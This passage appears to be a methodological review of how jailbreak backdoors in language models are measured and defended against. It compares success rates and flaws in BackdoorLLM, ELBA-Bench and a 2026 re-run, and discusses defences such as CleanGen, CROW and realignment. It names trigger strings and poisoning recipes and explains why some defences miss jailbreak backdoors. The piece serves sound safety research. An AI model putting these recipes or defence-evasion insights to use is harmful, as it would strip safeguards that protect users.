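The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and −1 the reverse order. The phrase list's ranking of the jailbreaks was closer to the reverse of the human order than to the human order itself. The StrongREJECT judge's good result is unsurprising because its designers reported it, but HarmBench, a classifier from another group, did almost as well in the same test.

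The fourth column matters most for backdoors. The two best judges have small average errors partly because most replies in the set were worthless and easy to score as 0. On replies with some harmful content, they were off by about a fifth of the scale. A working jailbreak backdoor produces mostly such replies, so these judges are least precise on the replies used to measure its triggered ASR.

Graders can also miss harmful answers. Kumar and Ahuja remark that HarmBench's grader tends to mark some successful jailbreaks as harmless. They give no count, and the remark accompanies their example of a harmful answer placed between two innocent pieces of writing. Nguyen and colleagues' judge follows StrongREJECT's instructions but uses Qwen3. StrongREJECT's accuracy figures come from a different language model, so they don't cover this judge, which nobody has tested against independent labels. Qwen3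 also helped write or steer some of the attacks it later judged.

### Scoring with a clean reward model

Rando and Tramèr scored each reply with a clean reward model instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and looked for a drop in score when the trigger was present. They deleted the trigger before scoring because a reward model takes the prompt as input along with the reply, so "SUDO" at the end of a request might otherwise change the score of the same refusal.

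The method gives a continuous measure that can pick up small changes in tone, and it doesn't depend on a list of phrases. But a drop in average reward could mean that every reply became slightly worse or that a tenth of them became terrible, and a reader can't convert it into a success rate without choosing a threshold. The scores are also noisy, since the reward model agreed with human annotators on only about three pairs in four.

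A reward model fitted to harmlessness doesn't measure usefulness either. One of the 10% poisoned models answered a triggered question about framing a mayor for murder with "Got it!". Human annotators might well call that the more harmful of two replies, but it would be of no use to a criminal and should score close to 0 under StrongREJECT's instructions.

### BackdoorLLM's unnamed judge

In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues define their metric as the attack success rate with and without the trigger. For jailbreaking, they name the dataset and give the numbers of training and test requests. They don't name a judge in their description of the metrics, and it is unclear how they decided that a reply was a successful jailbreak. The benchmark does include GPT-4, but as a defence that tries to detect backdoored prompts.

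The scoring method matters little for targeted refusal, because the target is a stock sentence that almost any method would recognise, but it could completely change the result for jailbreaking, as the translation attack shows. If Li and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, their jailbreaking columns measure how often the model failed to refuse, and some of those replies may have been useless.

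### How much one percentage can tell

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty of a small test. If $k$ of $n$ requests succeed, the rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

One of BackdoorLLM's triggered rates for jailbreaking is 84.85%. That is 84 successes in 99 requests, although the paper gives 120 as the size of the test set, and no whole number out of 120 produces 84.85%. Taking 99 as the true size,

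$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8485 \times 0.1515}{99}} \approx 0.036, \qquad 1.96 \times 0.036 \approx 0.07.$$

The interval is about plus or minus 7 points, or roughly 78% to 92%, so two decimal places imply far more precision than the test supports. With 4 successes in 19, which matches one of the benchmark's untampered baselines, the same formula gives 21% plus or minus 18 points.

Comparisons between attacks are even less certain. If a second attack succeeded on 90 of the 99 requests, it would lead by 6 points, with an interval of about plus or minus 9 points if the two tests are treated as independent. Because both attacks faced the same requests, comparing them request by request could be more precise, but that requires the individual outcomes, and papers usually report only totals.

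The formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 0 successes in 99 requests, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. In that case, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about $3/n$, here 3%. An untriggered ASR of 0% on 99 requests is therefore compatible with a model that answers one harmful request in forty.

This interval accounts only for chance in the selection of test requests. It assumes that the requests are independent, which is doubtful for AdvBench because 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, by Souly, Lu and colleagues' count. It also leaves out variation between poisoned training runs, which a tester can measure only by training several models.

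The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many jailbreak papers count a request as a success if any of $K$ replies passes the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, with no jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of the three judges recorded a success. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated the share at roughly 42%, by a subjective standard.

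A tester who allows several attempts with the trigger has to allow the same number without it. Otherwise, part of the increase in success rate attributed to the trigger will come from the extra attempts. Rando and Tramèr avoided this problem by always taking the model's most probable next token, which gives one fixed reply per prompt. That makes the comparison fair, but it can miss harmful answers that the model gives only occasionally without the trigger.

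### Checks on harmless tasks

An attacker wants the model to stay useful, and a tester needs to know whether it has, because a damaged model can distort every rate above. Guo and colleagues' use of general benchmarks and the tests for over-refusal in the near-constant poisoning study are checks of this kind. Some papers use perplexity instead, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

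$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big),$$

and lower values mean more predictable text. Li and colleagues report it for models before and after each defence, as a measure of general quality. It would expose a model that had begun to babble, but a fluent wrong answer can have a low perplexity, so it is a poor substitute for testing whether the model can still do its work.

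*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes backdoor benchmarks for concentrating on ASR and neglecting performance on clean inputs and the stealth of the attack. It covers 12 attacks and 12 language models. Besides ASR, it measures accuracy on clean examples, how often a false trigger activates the backdoor, and how much a trigger changes a text's meaning and perplexity.

A high ASR does not show that a backdoor responds only to its intended trigger. In a tweet classification task, an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat that uses several trigger words together had an ASR of 100%, but false triggers also activated it 99% of the time. Another attack on the same model had a lower ASR, 88.25%, but false triggers activated it only 8.75% of the time. Ranking the attacks by ASR alone would put the first ahead, although the model barely distinguished its trigger from false ones.

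The criticism is a little unfair to BackdoorLLM, which reports an untriggered ASR for seven of its eight attacks. ELBA-Bench covers jailbreaking in less detail than classification. For AdvBench, it reports an ASR and a refusal rate, but no false-trigger rate or score on harmless tasks. ELBA-Bench defines the refusal rate as the share of poisoned samples that the model refuses, yet one attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat has a refusal rate of 97.5% and an ASR of 87.0%. A model can't refuse 97.5% of a set of prompts and comply with 87% of the same set. The refusal rate was presumably measured on harmful requests without the trigger, which would make the untriggered ASR at most about 2.5% and the trigger gain at least 84.5 points.

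## How do the published comparisons rank attacks on this target?

Three published comparisons score several backdoor attacks on removing refusals, but they don't rank the attacks consistently. In BackdoorLLM, five poisoning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat score within about six percentage points of one another. In ELBA-Bench, the scores of six attacks on the same model span 72 points. In a 2026 re-run of older attacks on a newer Llama model, the older attack with the highest success rate when triggered had destroyed the model's safety training, so its trigger made no difference.

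### How BackdoorLLM set up its attacks

Reese and colleagues call BackdoorLLM one of the first benchmarks designed for backdoors in large language models. Li and colleagues released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS 2025. They implemented eight attacks but reported jailbreaking scores for only six. They tested the other two on different tasks, using classification and sentiment steering for the weight-editing attack and reasoning questions for the attack that targets step-by-step reasoning.

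Five of the six attacks poison the data for supervised fine-tuning. To plant a jailbreak backdoor, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model on 400 harmful requests with the trigger and harmful answers, and 400 harmful requests with no trigger and refusals. Both sets presumably contain the same requests, because AdvBench has only 520 and they set 120 aside for testing. Half of the examples are poisoned, compared with a tenth in the smallest datasets of the near-constant poisoning study.

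The five attacks have names from earlier papers, but Li and colleagues used the same fine-tuning procedure for all of them. They differ mainly in the trigger:

- **BadNets** inserts the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random place in the request.
- **VPI** puts "Discussing OpenAI" at the start.
- **Sleeper** puts "Current year: 2024" at the start.
- **MTBA**, a multi-trigger attack, inserts one of these three strings, chosen at random for each request.
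- **CTBA**, a composite-trigger attack, inserts all three into the same request.

The jailbreaking columns therefore compare three strings in five arrangements.

### Five attacks, six requests apart

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues report the two rates but not trigger gain, so the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Attack | Untriggered ASR | Triggered ASR | Trigger gain (recalculated) |
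|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 35.40% | 87.88% | 52.5 points |
| VPI | 38.40% | 81.82% | 43.4 points |
| Sleeper | 32.32% | 82.83% | 50.5 points |
| MTBA | 36.36% | 83.84% | 47.5 points |
| CTBA | 27.27% | 84.85% | 57.6 points |

Li and colleagues judge a backdoor more effective if its triggered ASR is higher, which puts BadNets first and VPI last. But the triggered rates fit a test set of 99 requests, not the stated 120. They correspond to 87, 84, 83, 82 and 81 successes, so first and last differ by only six requests, or about six percentage points. If the tests are treated as independent, the interval around that gap is about plus or minus 10 points, so another 99 requests could easily have produced a different order.

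Ranking by trigger gain puts CTBA (57.6 points) ahead of BadNets (52.5 points). The order changes mostly because the attacks differ by 11 requests in the untriggered column. This ranking is no more certain than the first. CTBA leads VPI by 14 points, but the interval around that lead is about plus or minus 17 points because each gain combines the sampling error of two rates.

Whether CTBA really beats BadNets also depends on what the attacker wants. BadNets answered three more requests with the trigger, and CTBA answered eight fewer without it. Suppose an attacker scores a backdoor as

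$$T - wU,$$

where $T$ is the triggered rate, $U$ the untriggered rate and $w$ the importance of staying hidden. Trigger gain is the case $w = 1$. CTBA scores higher than BadNets whenever

$$w > \frac{87.88 - 84.85}{35.40 - 27.27} \approx 0.37.$$

An attacker would choose CTBA if they expected a safety audit and BadNets if they expected none. VPI, Sleeper and MTBA score worse than CTBA in both columns, so none of them ranks first for any positive $w$.

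The same five attacks differ clearly when the target is sentiment steering. On the same model, their triggered rates were 5.08% for Sleeper, 13.79% for VPI, 18.56% for MTBA, 63.33% for CTBA and 65.00% for BadNets. Several of these percentages are consistent with about 60 test prompts and cannot come from the 200 that Li and colleagues mention, but a 60-point gap would be clear even in a test that small. For targeted refusal, the rates ranged from 54.91% to 98.99%.

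Li and colleagues suggest that Sleeper steers poorly because a number such as "2024" has too little distinct meaning for a large model to link it to a behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same string made this model comply with 82.83% of harmful requests, and Llama-2-13B-Chat with 92.93%. It is more likely that steering is harder than jailbreaking. A weak trigger may not be enough to teach the model a new output, but with 400 poisoned examples every string in the benchmark could lift a restriction, so this version of the jailbreaking test is too easy to show which trigger is better.

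### The model matters more than the attack

Li and colleagues ran the same five attacks on four chat models. The next table shows the average result of the five attacks on each model. These averages are recalculated from the individual rows because a few of the printed averages don't match the rows. The largest error is in the targeted refusal column, where the paper gives 92.09% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but the five rows average 84.09%.

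| Model | Untampered, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Trigger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.1% | 34.0% | 84.2% | 50.3 points |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 10.3% | 89.8% | 79.5 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.1% | 36.0% | 84.2% | 48.2 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 57.6% | 88.9% | 31.3 points |

The triggered rates are again close together, between 84% and 90%, but the average gain ranges from 31 to 80 points across models. Within any one model, the best and worst attacks differ in gain by only 11 to 18 points. A paper that tested any of these attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat would therefore report a much larger gain than a paper that tested any of them on Mistral.

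The convincing evidence comes from Llama-2-13B-Chat. The untampered model answered about a tenth of the harmful requests, and so did the backdoored copies without the trigger. With the trigger, the backdoored copies answered nine in ten. Adding the trigger to the untampered model's prompts raised its rate only to 15.8%, so the trigger does little without the poisoned training.

Mistral showed nearly the opposite pattern. The original model complied with about 84% of harmful requests, and backdoor training raised that by four or five points, to 88.9%, when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the change was larger, and the backdoored copies' compliance rate was 27 points lower than the original's.

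Li and colleagues cite the untriggered jailbreak rates of the VPI and MTBA copies, 61.70% and 61.22%, as evidence that Mistral itself is vulnerable. But those rates were measured after the backdoor training, and the original model's rate was higher. They also write that the triggers sharply increased jailbreaking on all models, which holds for Mistral only if the triggered rate is compared with the backdoored copy's own untriggered rate.

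CTBA had the largest trigger gain on three of the four models, and the lowest untriggered rate on the same three. Its three trigger strings together may be easier for a model to tell apart from ordinary text, which would help the model learn to drop refusals only when they appear. The strings also make the prompt more conspicuous, but BackdoorLLM doesn't measure this or report what happens when only one or two of them are present. In ELBA-Bench's tweet task, false triggers nearly always set off the composite-trigger attack, so a low untriggered rate on plain requests doesn't prove that the backdoor responds only to the full trigger.

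### What the appendix adds

Li and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned examples for three of the attacks. Increasing it from 100 to 400 raised the triggered rate from 82.71% to 87.88% for BadNets, from 85.50% to 94.85% for Sleeper, and from 81.20% to 89.47% for VPI. These gains are between 5 and 9 points, and most of the BadNets gain came by 200 examples. This agrees with the fine-tuning studies in which 100 examples were enough.

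The last row is harder to reconcile with the main results, which also used 400 poisoned examples. The BadNets figure is identical to the main result for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which suggests that the ablation used the same model. But Sleeper scored 82.83% in the main results and 94.85% here, and VPI scored 81.82% there and 89.47% here. The ranking therefore changes from BadNets, Sleeper, VPI in the main results to Sleeper, VPI, BadNets in the ablation. If the set-ups were the same, rerunning an attack can move its score by 8 to 12 points, which is more than the spread among the five attacks. If the set-ups differed, the paper doesn't describe how.

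The appendix also reports triggered rates on two more models:

| Model | BadNets | Sleeper | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 84.21% | 100.00% | 89.47% |
| Llama-70B-Chat | 84.21% | 85.71% | 81.25% |

The Qwen figures correspond to 16, 19 and 17 successes out of 19. If the test had 19 requests, Sleeper succeeded on three more than BadNets. By the usual rule of thumb, a perfect score on a test that small is compatible with a true success rate of about 84%. Li and colleagues describe the same result as evidence that triggers of this kind are highly effective outside the Llama family.

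The three Llama-70B-Chat figures can't share a test set of 120 requests or fewer. The simplest fractions that produce them are 16/19, 6/7 and 13/16, and no number up to 120 is a multiple of all three denominators. The test sets also seem to differ for Mistral in the main results, where both of CTBA's rates fit 94 requests and both of MTBA's fit 98. These are inferences from rounded percentages, and the paper does not explain the differences. Li and colleagues may have dropped replies on which the judge failed. The attacks don't all seem to have been tested on the same requests, which rules out the request-by-request comparison that might have separated scores this close.

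Neither of these extra models has an untriggered rate, and neither does the ablation, so they can't show whether the backdoors were hidden.

### Activation steering and the format of the question

The sixth attack with a jailbreaking score is the Trojan Activation Attack, or TA2. To push the target model towards harmful output, the attacker adds a steering vector to its activations while it runs, without changing the training data or the weights. The attacker builds this vector from the difference between the target model's activations for a clean answer and for a harmful answer taken from a second model without safety training.

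In this attack the vector replaces the trigger, so the untriggered rate is the ordinary model's rate. The attacker must control the computer running the model, and someone with that much control has little need for a secret trigger.

Li and colleagues tested TA2 with freeform prompts, where the model responds directly to the harmful request, and with multiple-choice prompts, where it chooses between a clean answer and one written by the model without safety training.

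| Model | Freeform, without and with vector | Multiple choice, without and with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.42% → 51.15% | 24.04% → 67.50% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.27% → 25.38% | 25.19% → 98.46% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.27% → 67.69% | 67.69% → 94.62% |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.23% → 70.19% | 5.19% → 71.92% |

On Llama-2-13B-Chat, TA2 either has no useful effect or succeeds almost every time, depending on the format. Li and colleagues conclude that TA2 is ineffective on more capable models by comparing the 13B model's freeform score, 25.38%, with the multiple-choice scores of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna, 67.50% and 71.92%. But the 13B model has the highest multiple-choice score of the four models. Their conclusion does hold in the freeform format, where the vector has no useful effect on the 13B model or Llama-3-8B.

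The freeform result is what matters for a jailbreak backdoor, because somebody who wants harmful instructions needs the model to write them. In the multiple-choice test, the harmful text is already in the prompt and the model only has to prefer it. Pushing activations in one direction may produce that preference much more easily than a long, coherent answer.

Even the freeform scores are hard to compare with those of the poisoning attacks. All sixteen rates in the table could come from testing on 520 requests, which is all of AdvBench, but only one, 67.50%, could come from testing on 120. If Li and colleagues tested on all 520, the test included the 400 requests they assigned to building the attack. They also tuned the vector's strength separately for each model and format, choosing the value with the highest ASR among those that kept the text readable. The appendix doesn't mention using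 separate requests for this tuning, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

The rates for untampered models also differ from the benchmark's own main results. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 10.5% of harmful requests there and 28.27% here, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 34.1% there and 68.27% here. Different prompt wording, a different judge, or the difference between about 19 requests and 520 could each account for some of this. A single ranking of TA2 and BadNets would mix these differences with the effect of the attack.

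### A rival team's re-run

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, re-ran several older attacks as baselines for their new attack. They tested each on 208 AdvBench requests, with and without the trigger. They used an open-weight safety model from OpenAI to judge the replies and instructed it to count a reply as a success only if it contained detailed harmful content, so empty promises to help counted as failures.

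The comparison covers three older methods. *Plain SFT* pairs requests containing the trigger with answers and requests without it with refusals, much as BackdoorLLM's poisoning attacks do. *Long trigger*, the attack by Cao and colleagues, uses a longer phrase. *JailbreakLoRA*, by Wei and colleagues (2026), hides the backdoor in a small add-on to the model's weights, of the kind people share online, and is designed to keep the add-on useful for its advertised task. Its two variants balance these two aims differently. The gains are again recalculated.

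| Model and attack | Untriggered ASR | Triggered ASR | Trigger gain (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Plain SFT | 3.4% | 95.2% | 91.8 points |
| Long trigger | 1.4% | 97.1% | 95.7 points |
| JailbreakLoRA, loss variant | 98.1% | 97.6% | −0.5 points |
| JailbreakLoRA, gradient variant | 53.4% | 42.3% | −11.1 points |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | | | |
| Plain SFT | 2.4% | 99.0% | 96.6 points |
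| Long trigger | 1.9% | 98.6% | 96.7 points |
| JailbreakLoRA, loss variant | 97.1% | 96.2% | −0.9 points |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | | | |
| Plain SFT | 3.4% | 1.4% | −2.0 points |
| Long trigger | 1.4% | 22.0% | 20.6 points |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the loss variant of JailbreakLoRA has the highest triggered ASR of the older attacks. But the resulting model also answers 98.1% of harmful requests without the trigger, so it has no safeguards. By trigger gain, the loss variant ranks below the two attacks it beats on triggered ASR. With the gradient variant, the trigger made harmful answers less common.

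The results of the other two attacks on this model are too similar to rank one above the other. Long trigger succeeded on 202 of the 208 triggered requests and plain SFT on 198. Without the trigger, the model complied with three requests after the long trigger attack and seven after plain SFT.

Switching the target from Llama to Gemma 4 changes the results more than switching attacks does. Plain SFT fell from 95.2% on Llama to 1.4% on Gemma 4, and long trigger fell from 97.1% to 22.0%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that Gemma 4's safety training may resist these recipes better, and that its architecture or tokenizer may also contribute. Recipes developed for older models may also need adjustment. Qi, Panda and colleagues got 82.3% from an earlier Gemma chat model with 100 poisoned examples, so not all Gemma models are resistant. The 1.4% result doesn't establish the limit of what plain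 SFT can do to Gemma 4.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues re-ran the rival attacks to compare them with their own new method, which looks better if the rivals score poorly. They say they kept to the original configurations, but their JailbreakLoRA results in particular may reflect a poor reproduction more than the method itself, since its designers are unlikely to have intended a trigger that has no effect. The strong scores for plain SFT and long trigger on Llama and Qwen are easier to trust because they make the new method look less impressive.

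These results also fit poorly with BackdoorLLM's. Its BadNets backdoor is plain SFT with a one-word trigger, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with that backdoor answered 36.7% of untriggered requests, about ten times the rate for plain SFT on Llama-3.1-8B in the re-run. The rates for the untampered models differ by a similar amount, at 34.1% in BackdoorLLM and 0.0% in the re-run. The Llama versions are different, but a gap this large probably means the two tests used different judges. The re-run's strict judge would give a lower untriggered rate than a search for refusal phrases would, and BackdoorLLM doesn't name its judge for this target.

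Zhang, Sun and colleagues also scored two older backdoored models released by other researchers. One, a Llama-2-7B checkpoint from Rando and Tramèr's work on poisoned RLHF, answered 26.9% of triggered requests. The figure is low, but Rando and Tramèr had measured a fall in reward and never claimed a particular share of detailed harmful answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues published no score for the same model without its trigger, so the trigger's effect on this rate is unknown.

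Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested a reproduction of Anthropic's sleeper agents, built on Mistral-7B. They used 88 AdvBench requests about code and cybersecurity because the model was built to misbehave in that area. It scored 93.2%, but it has no untriggered score. The 93.2% isn't directly comparable with the 87.76% of BackdoorLLM's "Sleeper" attack on Mistral, which is a different backdoor tested on different requests.

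### ELBA-Bench and the benchmarks of 2026

ELBA-Bench has a jailbreaking column too, although Liu, Liang and colleagues list AdvBench under "toxic response generation". They scored six fine-tuning attacks. UBA is Cao and colleagues' attack, CBA is the composite-trigger method behind CTBA, TPLLM targets add-on modules, and GBTL uses an automatically optimised trigger. These are the triggered rates:

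| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPLLM | 87.00% | 88.00% | 93.00% |
| UBA | 85.50% | 80.50% | 89.00% |
| CBA | 69.00% | 79.50% | 31.00% |
| BadNets | 44.00% | 84.00% | 90.50% |
| GBTL | 27.50% | 49.00% | 33.00% |
| VPI | 14.75% | 78.25% | 80.25% |

In this comparison, results on Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 14.75% to 87.00% across attacks, a far wider gap than sampling error could explain. BackdoorLLM's narrow spread therefore comes from its set-up, which uses identical training data and a large amount of poisoned data, and doesn't show that all attacks are equally good at removing refusals.

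TPLLM ranks first on all three models, which is the closest any of these comparisons comes to a stable ranking. Liu, Liang and colleagues attribute its success to its longer trigger. This is plausible, since UBA also has a longer trigger and does consistently well. But the attacks differ in other ways, so testing the explanation would require varying one attack's trigger length and keeping the rest of it fixed.

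The ranking of attacks below TPLLM varies by model. CBA is third on Llama-2-7B-Chat and last on Mistral, while BadNets is fourth on Llama-2-7B-Chat and second on Mistral. GBTL succeeded on nearly every input in several classification tasks, including 100% on film reviews with Llama-2-7B-Chat, but it removed refusals on only 27.50% of AdvBench requests with the same model. An attack's success at flipping labels is evidently a poor predictor of its ability to remove refusals.

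Two attacks, BadNets and VPI, appear under the same names in BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench, but their scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat differ widely. BadNets scores 87.88% in BackdoorLLM and 44.00% in ELBA-Bench, and VPI scores 81.82% and 14.75%. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the BadNets scores are much closer, at 90.91% and 84.00%. Liu, Liang and colleagues compare ELBA-Bench with BackdoorLLM by number of attacks, datasets and models, which doesn't help explain the gap. ELBA-Bench's VPI scores may also come from a different number of requests, because they fit a total of 400, while every other score in the column fits 200.

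ELBA-Bench reports refusal rates instead of untriggered ASR. If those rates are for requests without the trigger, as the figures imply, the trigger's minimum possible gain in ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat ranges from 9 points for VPI to 84.5 for TPLLM. Ranking the six attacks by this minimum gain gives the same order as ranking them by triggered ASR, which held up less well in the other two comparisons. The order is the same because all six backdoored models still refused at least 87.5% of requests, so no attack ranked high by weakening refusals in general.

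Later benchmarks have not settled the ranking. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares backdoors on Llama-2 chat models at several poisoning rates, measuring effectiveness, preserved usefulness, resistance to defences and cost. The backdoors it tests aim to produce biased output, so it reports no jailbreaking results.

### What a table needs before it can rank attacks

A ranking needs both rates for every attack, measured on the same requests, plus the untampered model's rates with and without each attack's trigger string. The table should also give counts, such as "84 of 99", so readers can see when the number of requests changes between rows.

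A reliable comparison also needs enough test requests. Suppose two attacks truly succeed on 82% and 88% of requests. To detect that difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly 550 requests for each attack, if the two tests are independent. AdvBench has 520, and far fewer are left for testing if it is also used for training. Testing both attacks on the same requests and reporting each outcome could reduce the number needed, but only if the two models tend to fail on the same requests.

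None of the tables above includes the variation between repeated training runs of the same attack, which BackdoorLLM's ablation suggests can reach 8 to 12 points. If that is typical, a six-point difference between two single runs doesn't show which attack is stronger, and testing on more requests wouldn't help. Comparisons need several poisoned models per attack, with the spread reported beside the average.

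The same judge has to score every row, and it has to check that the answers are useful.

Finally, a fair ranking has to compare attacks that require the same access. Nguyen and colleagues cite a paper on prompt jailbreaks whose title states that success rates aren't comparable across papers without a shared threat model, and the same applies to backdoors. BadNets needs poisoned examples in somebody's training set, while TA2 needs control of the machine that runs the model. Ranking them in a single column would reflect the attackers' access as much as how well their methods work. A comparison of attacks with the same access should use the same number of poisoned examples on several models, including at least one that refuses nearly everything before the attack.

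## Do defences that stop other backdoors stop this one?

Often they don't. In BackdoorLLM, a defence called CleanGen cut the average success rate of targeted refusal backdoors to 0.09% but left the rate for jailbreak backdoors at 42.22%, and five other defences had almost no effect on jailbreaking. None of those defences trained the model to refuse. Later experiments that did so removed some jailbreak backdoors completely, but others survived.

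### Six defences on one model

Li and colleagues applied six defences, one at a time, to copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat that carried the benchmark's five poisoning backdoors:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on 100 harmless instructions and answers from Alpaca, in the hope of overwriting the backdoor.
- **Quantisation** stores each weight as one of only 16 values, in case the backdoor depends on fine detail in the weights.
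- **Pruning** sets half the weights to zero, choosing those that matter least when the model reads Wikipedia text.
- **Temperature search** leaves the weights alone and changes how randomly the model picks each word.
- **CleanGen** checks each word the model produces against a second, reference model, and replaces suspicious words.
- **CROW** starts from the observation that a clean model's activations change smoothly from layer to layer, while a trigger makes them jump. The defender disturbs the model's internal representation of harmless prompts to provoke such jumps, then trains the model to smooth them out.

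The table gives the average triggered ASR over the five backdoors. The first jailbreaking figure comes from the benchmark's attack results, for reasons explained below.

| Defence | Targeted refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Quantisation | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Temperature search | 18.05% | 83.57% |
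| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |

The defences also had some weak results in the refusal column. Quantisation had little effect, and the fine-tuning average combines results ranging from 8.50% for the "Current year: 2024" trigger to 70.11% for "BadMagic".

Temperature search probably did more harm than the benchmark measured. Li and colleagues chose a temperature of 3.0 for the refusal backdoors. At that setting, a word that was ten times as likely as another becomes only about twice as likely ($10^{1/3} \approx 2.15$), so a model may be unable to finish any sentence, including its stock apology. They report the same perplexity with and without this defence, which suggests that they computed it from the unchanged weights and that it could not reflect garbled output.

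They also asked GPT-4 to judge whether a prompt contained a trigger. It did poorly on the refusal backdoors, whose triggered prompts are ordinary questions with an odd phrase added.

### A baseline from the wrong column

The paper's defence table lists an average success rate of 96.14% for the jailbreak backdoors before any defence is applied, but its attack results give 84.24% for the same five backdoors on the same model. The higher figure is almost certainly a copying error. The five rates it averages (100.00%, 95.45%, 98.81%, 87.50% and 98.94%) exactly match, row by row, the attack results for sentiment misclassification, where the trigger makes the model mislabel reviews.

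Two more details in the paper suggest that the printed baselines are wrong. Li and colleagues write that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised the success rate of jailbreak backdoors, but neither defence raises it above the printed baselines. Compared with the rates in the attack results, CROW raises it for four of the five backdoors and fine-tuning for two. The attack results and the pruning and quantisation figures also correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 99 requests, but four of the five printed baselines don't.

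Because of the error, fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning, temperature search and CROW each seem to lower the attack success rate by 10 to 13 points from a baseline of 96.14%. Compared with the correct baseline of 84.24%, the changes range from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 1.4. Sampling error is about three points even for an average over all five backdoors, so these defences had no measurable effect, whereas CleanGen halved the success rate.

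This table is from the preprint. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version gives no defence figures, so it's worth checking the 96.14% against the full conference version before quoting it. Correcting the number strengthens the main conclusion that existing defences don't work against backdoored jailbreaking. The team repeated this conclusion in its conference slides, *Backdoors on LLMs* (2025).

### Why a stock apology is easier to catch

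CleanGen relies on the suspect model giving a high probability to a word that a clean model would almost never choose. For each word $t$ it computes a suspicion score,

$$s(t) = \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(t)}{p_{\text{reference}}(t)},$$

and replaces the word if the score reaches a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 20.

Suppose a triggered model with a refusal backdoor is asked how to boil rice. It gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 as the first word, while the reference model gives it 0.001. The score is 950, so CleanGen replaces the word. Since the backdoor always produces the same apology, this check works on every question.

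Suppose a model with a jailbreak backdoor gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of its answer to a harmful request, and the reference model gives it 0.1. The score is 9, so CleanGen keeps the word. No probability exceeds 1, so a word can't reach the threshold if the reference model gives it more than 5%. How strict CleanGen is therefore depends on its reference model, which Li and colleagues don't name in describing their set-up. Once the answer has begun, the two models may also give similar probabilities to the words that follow, because even a safety-trained model often continues a harmful answer that someone has started for it.

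The choice of training data is a simpler explanation for the fine-tuning results than the contrast between fixed and open-ended replies. Each of the 100 Alpaca pairs shows the model answering a harmless request, which directly contradicts a refusal backdoor but not a jailbreak backdoor.

Li and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning weakened the model's safety training, as harmless fine-tuning did to GPT-3.5 Turbo in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Testing the defended models on harmful requests without the trigger would show whether this happened, but the defence table gives only the triggered rate and perplexity.

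### Realignment, which trains on refusals

If the training data is the problem, realignment should do better, because it trains on harmful requests paired with refusals.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested it when they re-ran older attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, alongside CROW, pruning, quantisation, BEEAR (a method built for backdoors that remove safety behaviour) and a defence applied while the model generates text. The table shows their triggered success rates beside BackdoorLLM's averages.

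| Defence | BackdoorLLM average, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Plain SFT backdoor, Llama-3.1-8B | Long-trigger backdoor, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.24% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| Realignment | not tested | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| BEEAR | not tested | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| CROW | 85.62% | 7.2% | 75.5% |
| Pruning | 85.66% | 74.0% | 85.6% |
| Changes to text generation | 83.57% | 88.5% | 95.7% |
| Quantisation | 83.03% | 97.1% | 96.2% |

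Realignment removed the plain backdoor entirely and most of the long-trigger backdoor. BEEAR, which also trains on refusals, did about as well. Pruning, quantisation and changes to text generation, which don't teach the model anything about harmful requests, left most of the backdoor in place in both studies.

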